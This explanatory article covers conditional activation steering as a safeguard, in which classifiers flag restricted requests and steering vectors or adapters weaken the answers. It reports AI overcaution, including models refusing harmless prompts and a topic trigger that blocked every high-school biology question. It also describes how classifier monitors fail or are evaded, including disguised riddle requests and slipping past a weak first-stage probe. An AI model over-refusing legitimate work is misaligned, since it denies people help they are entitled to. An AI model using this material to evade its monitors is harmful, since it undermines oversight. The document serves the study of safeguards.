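# Side effects of activation steering applied only to flagged requests

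## How a classifier and a steering vector combine into a safeguard

Conditional steering makes a language model worse at one kind of task, but only on flagged requests. The company that runs the model uses a classifier to check each request before the model answers. When the classifier flags a request as restricted, software weakens the answer by changing the model's activations as it generates text or by switching on a small set of extra weights. The customer still gets an answer from the same model.

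In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed a safeguard of this kind for its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's description, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), listed steering vectors among the possible methods for limiting help with frontier AI development. Two days later Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a switch to a different model, according to the changelog of its *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model.

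### Tokens, layers and activations

To prepare text for a language model, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. For each token, a layer computes an update from the current vectors of that token and earlier ones, then adds it to the token's vector, which accumulates information with each layer. After the last layer, the model uses the newest token's vector to calculate each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

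The vector at a given layer for a given token is an activation, written h. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) studies several open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A request of 500 tokens produces 16,000 activations, or about 65 million numbers. Everything the model computes afterwards depends on them, so anyone who can edit them while the model runs can change its answer without retraining it. The provider can do this, but an ordinary customer cannot.

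### Building a steering vector

A steering vector, v, is a fixed list of numbers as long as an activation. The usual recipe compares two sets of text. Researchers run the model on examples that show some behavior and on examples that lack it, record the activations at one layer, average each set, and subtract:

v = (mean activation with the behavior) − (mean activation without it)

Any two texts differ in many ways, including topic, length and tone. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that most of these differences cancel out over many examples, leaving the direction along which the two sets of texts consistently differ. The sets need not be huge. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) used 700 examples of each kind to steer a model away from a single concept such as football.

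Steering then means adding the vector to the activation, multiplied by a strength α:

h' = h + α·v

Consider a simplified example in which activations have three numbers instead of 4,096. Suppose a provider wants worse engineering answers, so it computes the steering vector v by subtracting the average activation for competent solutions from the average for clumsy ones. If the clumsy average is (2.0, 0.5, −1.0) and the competent average is (1.0, 0.5, 1.0), then v is (1.0, 0, −2.0). Adding v with a strength α of 0.5 changes an activation of (0.8, 0.3, 1.2) to (1.3, 0.3, 0.2). The middle number does not change because it is the same in both averages.

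α has to be found by trial. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports strengths of 4, 8 and 12, adding the vector to make a model more inclined to call an external tool and subtracting it to make the model less inclined. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) never needed more than 0.75 in magnitude to steer the open model Llama-2-7b-chat against harmful requests. These numbers are not comparable because the effect also depends on the length of v. The trade-off between steering's intended effect and the quality of the model's responses does recur. At the strongest setting that Stickland and colleagues tried on the original model, the success rate of one attack fell from 92 to 74 percent, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality marked out of ten, also fell from 6.53 to 4.67.

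The vector may also carry more than its maker intended. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes mean-difference vectors as entangled, with several concepts packed into one direction. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, measured this problem for workplace values. They built separate vectors for integrity, compliance and accountability and compared them by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarities between the three vectors ranged from 0.91 to 0.94, so they pointed in nearly the same direction. More carefully matched examples reduced the similarities to between 0.09 and 0.45 in absolute value. The study tested workplace values in small open models, and a capability in a large commercial model could behave differently. But a vector built by the same subtraction can have the same fault, because v also picks up whatever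 tended to accompany clumsy engineering in the examples.

### Adapters

An adapter does the same job through the model's weights, the numbers that are learned in training and stay fixed when the model runs. The usual type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds a correction ΔW, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction takes 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million for the matrix itself. A server can hold a correction that small in memory and switch it on for one request.

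Developers train an adapter on examples of the output they want. Its effect varies with the input, because the model multiplies ΔW by the activation, whereas a steering vector adds the same push every time. *CLEAR* (2026) puts the switch directly into the formula, with h' now standing for the output of the matrix:

h' = (W + g(x)·ΔW)·h

The adapter in that work makes a model decline harmful requests. A provider could instead train an adapter to make the model give mediocre answers, and keep the same switching mechanism.

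### The trigger

The term g(x) comes from the trigger, which is a classifier with a threshold. Some triggers are separate language models that process the request before the main model does. Others are probes, small classifiers that take the main model's activations as input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a probe takes very little additional compute, because the main model computes those activations anyway.

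A probe turns the activations into a score between 0 and 1. If the score for request x is above the threshold, g(x) is 1 and the request is flagged; otherwise g(x) is 0. Lowering the threshold catches more restricted requests but also flags more legitimate ones. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind minimized a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic instead set thresholds so that a classifier would flag 0.1 percent of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic in a trial run.

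Both teams were building for real products, so the evidence on triggers is much closer to a deployed safeguard than the evidence on steering vectors. But neither team steered the model when a request was flagged, and the Anthropic system refuses instead.

### One formula, one request

Put together, the parts give the formula for conditional steering:

h' = h + g(x)·α·v

Suppose a provider restricts help with training very large models, and a customer asks for code that spreads a training run over several thousand chips. The model has 32 layers. The provider runs a probe at layer 7 with a threshold of 0.80 and steers at layers 15 to 20.

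The first seven layers run as usual. The probe returns a score of 0.93, so g(x) is 1. Software then adds α·v to the activations at each layer from 15 to 20. The last twelve layers compute from the altered activations, which changes the probabilities for the next token. In the design of Lee and colleagues, once the trigger fires, the vector stays on for every later token, so the whole answer comes from altered activations. If the method works, the customer receives code that is worse than the model's best.

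A second customer asks for help with a spreadsheet. The probe returns 0.02, so g(x) is 0. Multiplying by g(x) makes the added term zero, so h' equals h and every activation is guaranteed to be the same as it would be without the safeguard.

Whether unflagged requests are left unchanged depends on the design. The gate in *CLEAR* can take any value between 0 and 1, so a request with a low score is still steered slightly. Stickland and colleagues retrained their base model to tolerate steering, so their unflagged requests also run on changed weights. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) checks for risk again at every token and opens the gate from the next token onward. The output follows the original model exactly while the gate is closed, but steering can start partway through an answer.

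Conditional steering uses a trigger, whereas always-on steering sets g(x) to 1 for every request. Lee and colleagues showed a drawback of always-on steering with a refusal vector: a small model declined to name two countries that use the euro, but attempted an answer once a condition controlled the vector. Unlearning permanently changes the model to suppress the chosen knowledge for all users, flagged or not. A refusal withholds the answer in a way the user can see. Fallback sends the flagged request to a less capable model running normally, and Anthropic's apps display a notice naming the model that answered.

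GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* distinguishes safeguards trained into a model from those placed around a deployed model, such as monitoring. Conditional steering shares features with both, because monitoring triggers a response that takes place inside the model.

### Three questions, and how to count errors

If unflagged requests are untouched, side effects occur only in answers to flagged ones. Evaluating the safeguard then means asking which requests the classifier flags, how much of the target capability steering removes, and what else steering changes in the answer. Crude steering with an accurate classifier can harm far fewer legitimate users than fairly gentle steering with an inaccurate one.

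Counting the errors takes a few definitions. A true positive is a restricted request that the trigger flags. A false positive is a legitimate request that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that end up flagged:

false-positive rate = false positives / all legitimate requests

Flag precision starts from the flags instead and gives the share of them that are right:

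flag precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

The two figures can look very different for the same trigger. Take a trigger that catches 90 percent of restricted requests and has a false-positive rate of 0.05 percent, and run it on a million requests:

| Restricted requests per million | True positives | False positives | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 500 | 26% |
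| 2,000 | 1,800 | 499 | 78% |

The rows differ only in their traffic. When restricted requests are rarer, a larger share of flags falls on people who asked for nothing restricted.

Published reports often give neither the false-positive rate nor the precision. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flags 0.05 percent of all traffic. The false-positive rate is therefore at most roughly 0.05 percent, since wrong flags cannot outnumber flags, but the precision could be anything from zero to 100 percent. Stickland and colleagues come closer to reporting a false-positive rate, because they ran their triggers on the ordinary questions of MT-Bench. Their probe flagged one in five of these questions, while Llama Guard 2, a much larger, separate classifier, flagged none. The probe was a simple research prototype from 2024, and the production systems at Google and Anthropic are far more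 refined.

Even so, if the trigger had the low error rate in the table's first row, nearly three in four weakened answers would go to people with legitimate requests.

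## What the trigger detects, and what it confuses

The legitimate requests that a trigger flags depend on what it measures. Designs differ in how they calculate the score, how much compute that takes, and how much of a conversation the score covers.

### Condition vectors

One kind of trigger is built in the same way as a steering vector. In conditional activation steering (CAST), Lee and colleagues build a second vector, the condition vector c, from prompts inside and outside a category. For their harmfulness condition, a language model wrote 4,050 harmful prompts covering 45 kinds of harm. The researchers matched each with an ordinary instruction from Alpaca, a public set of tasks for training chatbots. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt, then set c to the direction in which these averages varied most.

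To check a new request, software projects its activation h onto c, which keeps only the part of h that lies along c. It then computes the cosine similarity between h and that projection, and compares the result with a threshold θ:

g(x) = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, otherwise 0

Suppose h is (3, 0, 4) and c is (1, 0, 0). The projection is (3, 0, 0), and the cosine similarity is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6. With θ at 0.5, the trigger fires. (In practice Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a squashing function, tanh, before comparing.)

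A grid search sets the layer, the threshold θ and the direction of comparison to maximize the F1 score on the training prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged). The best settings vary a lot between models. They were layer 7 and a similarity below 0.048 for Hermes 2 Pro, and layer 2 and a similarity above 0.558 for Zephyr Beta. A provider that changes its model therefore has to fit the trigger again.

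The search also used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Restricted requests are much rarer in real traffic, so flag precision would be lower there.

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on seven open models, using 500 new Alpaca instructions and 450 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused without steering, with a refusal vector always on, and with CAST controlling the vector.

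| Model | Harmful: no steering | Harmful: always on | Harmful: CAST | Harmless: no steering | Harmless: always on | Harmless: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
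| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

Steering only the flagged prompts avoided most of the unwanted refusals and kept most of the wanted ones. But counting refusals underestimates how many prompts the trigger flags, because the vector does not always cause a refusal. On Danube 3, applying it to every prompt made the model refuse fewer than half of the harmless ones. If wrongly flagged prompts respond to the vector as other harmless prompts do, the trigger flagged about 2.6 percent of harmless prompts, although their refusal rate rose by only 1.2 percentage points.

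The test was also easy. A typical harmful prompt asked for insults, and a typical harmless one asked for two questions about computer networking. The results give little evidence of how the trigger handles requests that share a subject with the restricted ones.

### Probes

A linear probe also uses activations, but training sets its weights directly to reduce classification errors. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squashes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

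score = σ(w·h + b)

A long request has thousands of activations, so the probe needs a rule for combining them. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) compares three rules for detecting requests about biological weapons. The first averages the activations over all tokens. The second appends a question about whether the text is harmful and uses only the activation at the end of that question. The third keeps a running score, which starts at 0 and at each token becomes the average of that token's score and the previous running score. The request's score is the highest value the running score reaches. For example, token scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 give running scores of 0.05, 0.475 and 0.69, so the request scores 0.69.

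The averaging probe did worst, because a short dangerous passage barely moves the average of a long text. It performed worse than a separate classifier that used 0.6 percent of the main model's compute. The performance of the other two probes fell between that of classifiers that used 2 and 9 percent.

Long inputs also cause problems in production. Kramár and colleagues built probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones. Training on long inputs instead cost more than ten times as much. This matters for a safeguard on AI development because a request can include a whole codebase.

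### Separate classifiers and two-stage triggers

The alternative is to run a second language model as the classifier. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn from synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written description of allowed and restricted content. Cunningham and colleagues describe a version called an exchange classifier, which processes the request and then the answer as the main model writes it. Processing both together helps against disguised requests. In one of their examples, a riddle about "winter's breath" is a disguised question about making hydrochloric acid, and the answer looks innocent without the riddle. Disguises of this sort can also give the attacker less accurate answers. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74 percent to 32 percent in one case and 49 percent in the other.

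Running a capable classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so their final system has two stages. A probe scores every exchange, and those above a threshold go to a classifier fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. For a month from December 2025, the team ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent. The system used about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past it and found one serious weakness.

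The second stage therefore cleared roughly 109 of every 110 exchanges that the probe flagged. A provider that steered as soon as the probe fired would weaken about 110 times as many answers as one that waited for the second stage. The first stage can also miss attacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that if an attacker gets a request past the weak first classifier, the stronger one never processes it.

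A trigger with a low overall flag rate can still flag far more requests in some subjects than in others. When Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and their separate classifiers to flag the same share of ordinary chatbot conversations, the probe flagged more harmless science requests than the classifiers did. A trigger that flags 0.05 percent of all traffic could flag one in ten requests from a field that makes up 0.5 percent of it.

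### When a threshold does not carry over

The language of a prompt can also shift its score. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful prompts in languages with plenty of text on the web, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9 percent in languages with little, such as Swahili and Yoruba. In the languages with little text, the activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts, but harmful prompts scored lower, so a threshold fitted to the other languages could miss them.

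The remedy was to refit a small classifier and its threshold on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language. The classifier's output then determined whether a harmfulness direction was added to the activations or removed from them. Refusals of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages rose to 67.2 percent, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8 to 12.7 percent. With CAST, given the same examples, the refusal rates were 51.9 percent for harmful prompts and 18.3 percent for harmless ones.

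For each harmful prompt that still got an answer, Aziz and colleagues also identified what had gone wrong. In Gemma, 94 percent of these failures were trigger errors. In Qwen, 68 percent were cases where the trigger fired and the model answered anyway. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two types. A provider that measures only the final behavior cannot tell the two types apart, and a better threshold would fix most of Gemma's failures but not most of Qwen's.

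These were small models, and the trigger detected harmfulness rather than a technical subject. In a safeguard on a technical capability, scores could rise or fall from one language to another. Higher scores in a language would mean more false positives for its speakers.

### Topic and purpose

A trigger can detect only what is in the text, whereas a restriction usually concerns what somebody will do with the answer. Suppose a provider wants to avoid helping rivals build very large models. A student training a 100-million-parameter language model for a course asks why the training error jumps at step 2,000. An engineer at a rival company is about to train a model thousands of times larger, but first tries the recipe at 100 million parameters and gets the same jump. The engineer pastes in similar code and asks the same question.

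Two identical requests produce identical activations, so a trigger that uses only the activations must flag both or neither, whatever its threshold. If 95 of every 100 people who send this request are students, flagging it gives a precision of 5 percent, however good the classifier is.

Real requests usually contain more clues. The engineer's files may mention a cluster of several thousand chips, and the student's may include an assignment sheet. A trigger that covers the whole conversation can use these clues. But the engineer can delete the revealing lines, and a student working from a company's published code may have similar lines in their files.

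Training data can make a trigger depend even more on topic. In a second set of experiments, Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite ordinary instructions to involve one of five subjects, including law, health and crime, while keeping the sentence structure similar. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became a request for three aspects of copyright law. A condition vector could learn little besides subject from such examples. One rewrite labeled as crime planning asks for a fictional story about robbing a museum. When the researchers used a condition to make a model answer only one category, it worked better for hate speech, which was less similar to the other subjects, than for legal opinions.

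Anthropic's biology safeguard for Claude Fable 5 hands flagged requests to another model instead of steering, but it still shows how a topic trigger affects ordinary users. In June 2026 the website seconds0 published a test of the safeguard with 120 multiple-choice questions from academic exams. The safeguard blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. With only 15 questions per subject, the difference between high-school biology and virology may be chance, but blocking every high-school biology question shows that the trigger does not separate dangerous biology from the rest.

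Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August it rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt more harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. Some users could also see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

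The new biology boundary is narrower, but much of it still depends on the subject of the request. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to go to the other model, even from researchers developing drugs. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a request for help with that step could look much like one from a poisoner.

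Cybersecurity professionals develop exploits and break into systems during authorized tests, so whether a request is legitimate depends on "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" Anthropic acknowledges that its classifier cannot establish either, and the company expected to block such requests until it had better ways to limit access to trusted people. It also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to be more certain of catching harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this zone a safety margin. When the company retrained the classifier in June to stop one technique for getting around it, the new version flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

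Better training can reduce some confusion between similar requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) examines why models refuse harmless prompts that sound toxic. These prompts and toxic ones have similar gradients, which means that training on either kind changes the model's weights in similar ways. Teaching a model to refuse toxic prompts therefore also teaches it to refuse the harmless ones. Adding a training stage that made the model's internal features for the two kinds more distinct reduced the unnecessary refusals. The experiments changed the model itself, but a classifier trained on similar examples could have the same problem and benefit from the same remedy. The remedy would not help with the student and the engineer, because their requests contain no difference to learn.

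Asking people to state their purpose is a weak solution because anyone can claim a good one, and it can even backfire. In a small experiment in *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, adding that phrase to a harmless paraphrasing task increased refusals in some of the four models tested. Those refusals came from the models themselves rather than from a trigger, but a trigger trained on text about AI research could also react to the phrase.

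*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., OpenAI, 2025) argues that a yes-or-no decision based on the user's intent works poorly for biology and cybersecurity, because intent is easy to hide and a general answer is often safe where a detailed one is not. The paper's training method evaluates the answer instead. Conditional steering also still gives the customer an answer, but the decision to steer is yes-or-no, and the student gets the same weakened answer as the engineer.

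### Setting and releasing the flag

Conversations change subject, so the provider has to decide when the flag goes on and off. For example, a customer might ask about a spreadsheet, then about a training run, and then for a birthday poem.

CAST checks once, as the model first processes the prompt, and then steers either the whole answer or none of it. Suppose a user asks about a spreadsheet, then about training code, then for a poem, and only the training request is meant to trigger steering. If each message is checked separately, the training answer gets worse, while the spreadsheet answer stays normal and the poem should too. But a chat model's input at each turn is usually the whole conversation so far, so the training code is still in the input when the user asks for the poem and may trigger steering again.

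What happens then depends on how the trigger combines tokens. An average over all tokens falls as harmless text accumulates, so the flag eventually turns off. Averaging can also miss a restricted question that comes late. For example, 200 tokens about a training run after 3,800 about spreadsheets make up only 5 percent of the average. If the trigger instead keeps the highest running score, that score cannot fall while the training code remains in the text. One flag then lasts until the end if the provider applies the trigger to the whole conversation.

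A single check at the start also misses anything that becomes clear only in the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore update the score at every token and smooth it over neighboring tokens, so that one odd word does not set off the trigger. In their system, a single flag blocks everything that follows, which makes sense for a refusal because the answer ends there. A steered answer continues, so the provider has to decide whether to stop steering when the score drops.

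The SafeRI method of Ma and colleagues can stop steering after it has started. A long answer that touches on a restricted subject in one paragraph can therefore be normal in the others. But the model still builds on the sentences it wrote while steered, since they remain in its input. If the trigger's score hovers near the threshold, steering may also switch on and off within a paragraph.

The third option is to lock the flag on for the session. Anthropic's apps do this with the fallback for Fable 5. After one flagged request, the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. Similarly, after an API request falls back, Anthropic can send later turns straight to the fallback model. Locking makes it harder to split a restricted task into innocent-looking pieces after the first flag, but the weaker model also writes the poem. If the user switches back, the same safeguards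 may act again, as Anthropic warns users of its Opus 5 models.

The text that sets the flag need not come from the user. Anthropic's checks on Fable 5 cover files, web search results and stored memories as well as the latest message, so a request for a poem could trigger the safeguard because an attached folder contains an old training script. When several copies of a model share a job, a flag may affect only one of them. The software company Hyrax (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's developer guide that only the sub-agent whose request is refused falls back, while the rest of the session continues on Fable 5.

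## Whether a steering vector can suppress a capability

Once a request is flagged, the safeguard works only if the steering vector makes the model worse at the restricted task. Most published successes with steering vectors involve effects such as making a model refuse, flatter the user or change its tone. It is much less clear that adding a vector can take away an ability.

### Willingness, knowledge and skill

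In the earlier example of the customer who wants to spread a training run over several thousand chips, the model may decline even though it could have written the code, which is a lack of willingness. It may be unable to recall a fact the code depends on, such as how fast data moves between two chips, which is a lack of knowledge. Or it may recall all the relevant facts and still produce a design that leaves half the chips idle, which is a lack of skill.

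A safeguard that only makes a model unwilling to help leaves its underlying ability in place, so anyone who gets past the refusal gets the model's full help. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, using models that had learned facts about fictional authors. A gate recognized questions about the facts to be suppressed. In one version, it then added an instruction to refuse. In the other, it rotated the activations away from directions associated with those facts. The researchers scored forgetting from the probability that the model gave to the true answers, with higher scores for more forgetting. The refusal instruction scored 0.13 and the rotation 0.68. With the instruction, the model withheld the answers but still gave them a high probability.

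Even the rotation left the facts in the model's weights, so the model could still recall them whenever the gate stayed closed. The tests also covered isolated facts, in models with at most 8 billion parameters. A training run depends on a long series of engineering decisions, so a provider that restricts this work has to weaken the model's skill as well as its recall.

### The argument from one direction

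In principle, steering should be better at changing whether a model is willing to do a task than whether it is able to. A steering vector acts on whatever the model encodes along one direction, which is roughly how models encode refusal and tone. A skill such as designing a training pipeline may draw on many directions, most of which the model also uses for ordinary programming. If so, a vector can make the model refuse, but one meant to suppress the skill will either leave most of it intact or damage other skills too.

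The claim about one direction is exactly true at the layer where the provider adds the vector. Take any direction u perpendicular to v, so that u·v = 0. Then:

u·h' = u·(h + α·v) = u·h + α(u·v) = u·h

Steering does not change what the model stores along u. Later layers can still spread its effects, because they combine the numbers in each activation nonlinearly.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested whether a steering vector's direction matters or only its length. The study covered seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each question offered two answers, and Raj measured the probability the model assigned to the one showing the behavior. Vectors built for a behavior changed this probability by 12.4 percentage points on average. Random vectors of the same length hardly changed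 it, and neither did vectors built from the same examples with the labels scrambled.

A steering vector's direction matters, but it poorly predicts everything the vector will change. When Raj steered one behavior and measured another, the similarity between the two behaviors' vectors correlated at only 0.29 with the size and sign of the effect.

### Refusal and tone

Later research has found multiple directions for refusal, though early research suggested that a single direction controls it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built separate vectors for 11 kinds of refusal, from moral objections to complaints about missing information. The cosine similarities between them were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, so the vectors pointed in clearly different directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of activation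 space, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal.

But adding any of the 11 vectors had much the same effect. The test prompts were chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. With any one of the vectors added, Gemma 2 9B refused at least 92 percent of the harmful prompts and at least 93 percent of the harmless ones. The choice of vector mostly changed the wording of the refusal.

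Removing refusal was harder than adding it. Removing the main safety direction from Qwen's activations turned only 12.5 percent of its refusals into answers, while removing a direction built from all 11 kinds of refusal turned 87.1 percent. Suppressing a skill may be more like removing refusal than adding it, because the model can still use directions that the vector doesn't change.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared a much wider range of behaviors, building vectors for 50 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. They built each vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15. Another language model then scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed each behavior. The table compares steering with telling the same model how to behave.

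| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering's success with formatting varied widely. It could produce double spacing but often failed to produce capital letters. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a general disposition but cannot supply facts, such as the details of Curie's life. They tested only one small model at one layer, and steering might work better at other layers for the weaker categories. They also measured whether steering could add a behavior, while a safeguard has to remove an ability.

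### Skill

Research on task vectors supports the idea that a skill needs more than one direction. A task vector is a steering vector that makes a model perform a task without the examples it would otherwise need in the prompt. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that, in a simplified model, a single vector can produce only a narrow class of input-output rules. There was a similar limit in ordinary language models, where a vector for capitalizing letters could produce the right letter but not reliably its capital form. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) adds that a fixed vector cannot reproduce the effect of examples in the prompt, because that effect varies from query to query.

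These findings concern installing a skill, which requires the model to answer every input correctly. Suppressing a skill is easier because a safeguard only has to make enough answers wrong.

Results on suppression are mixed. Turani and colleagues tested CAST, the conditional steering method of Lee and colleagues, on the facts about fictional authors. On the smaller set of facts, CAST scored only 0.24 for forgetting in the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.08 in the 8-billion one, while their own method scored at least 0.53 in every Llama model. Unlike CAST, their method sorts the facts into clusters and builds a separate direction for each. A single vector for varied material can fail because conflicting directions cancel out when averaged.

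*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single steering vector with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of about 16,000. When enough tokens in a request activated features linked to dangerous biology, the method set those features to a large negative value. On biology questions that the small model Gemma 2 2B had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 100 to 29.6 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Accuracy on questions from other subjects stayed above 99 percent.

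Accuracy in other subjects is high largely because the trigger doesn't flag most of those questions, so the model answers them without steering. This accuracy provides little evidence about what happens when the trigger flags a harmless biology question by mistake. A score near chance could mean either that the model has lost the facts or that it can no longer answer questions properly.

There is less evidence on longer tasks. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3 8B along directions linked to mathematical skills improved its results on competition problems by up to 4.8 percent, counting a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. Fine-tuning along the same directions had a stronger effect. If steering against a capability reduced performance by a similar amount, it would be a weak safeguard. In robotics, *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*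 (2026) reports that editing a model's weights, rather than its activations, removed seven targeted skills, but in two cases also destroyed all the comparison skills. None of these experiments tested a task as long as designing a training pipeline.

### Disruption instead of removal

A provider may not need to find the directions behind a skill at all. Working code depends on many correct choices, so a push that makes each choice slightly less reliable can ruin the result. Suppose a program needs 200 independent choices, all of them correct. If the model gets each one right 99.9 percent of the time, the whole program is correct 82 percent of the time. At 99 percent per choice, that falls to 13 percent. (A model that can test and repair its code would lose less.)

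Raj found this kind of damage incidentally. Raj chose steering strengths meant to lower scores by no more than 3 percentage points on each of three general tests, two of knowledge and one of common sense. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, still fell by 10.2 points on average, although the vectors targeted behaviors unrelated to mathematics, such as sycophancy. The drop is uncertain in individual settings because Raj used only 64 problems, and it was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 settings.

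Steering can also make a model's answers false while leaving it able to write. In Bas and Novak's study, steering raised the score for hallucination, or making things up, by more than 60 points compared with prompting. A provider could in principle use such a vector to make technical answers unreliable without finding out how the model represents the technical skill.

This is a good reply to the argument from one direction, but it makes the safeguard less specific. A vector that works by general disruption also damages the ordinary programming, arithmetic and explanation in a flagged answer. The provider may accept that damage if the request was restricted, but if the flag was wrong, the customer loses much more than the restricted skill.

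It is also unclear whether disruption requires a particular direction, because Raj tested the random vectors on the seven behaviors, not on mathematics. A direct test would take a random vector and one built for the target capability, set their strengths to cause the same loss on that capability, and compare the damage to everything else.

### Finding a direction that works

A direction that detects a concept well may still be poor at controlling it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two versions of Gemma 2. Vectors made by subtracting averages were the best at detection, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For steering, a judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and the combined score heavily penalized failure on any of the three. The same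 vectors averaged 0.24 on this score, compared with 0.62 for LoRA adapters and 0.89 for an ordinary written instruction.

Sparse autoencoder features did even worse than these vectors in that comparison, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, later brought the features close to the adapter's level by selecting and labeling them better. The low scores were therefore due partly to the choice of direction and partly to the limits of steering.

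The text from which researchers collect activations also makes a large difference. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and varied only this text. They tested three open models on 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry, refusing, and giving readable but wrong answers. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the target behavior and remained readable.

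Vectors taken from the last token of a prompt, just before the model began to answer, succeeded 47.6 percent of the time, compared with 19.8 percent for vectors averaged over finished answers that showed the behavior. On 16 tasks such as giving a word's opposite, activations from just before the answer also steered far better than those from text that already contained it. Ye and colleagues conclude that a useful vector captures what the model is about to do. A provider that averages activations over finished examples of clumsy code would be using the weaker source.

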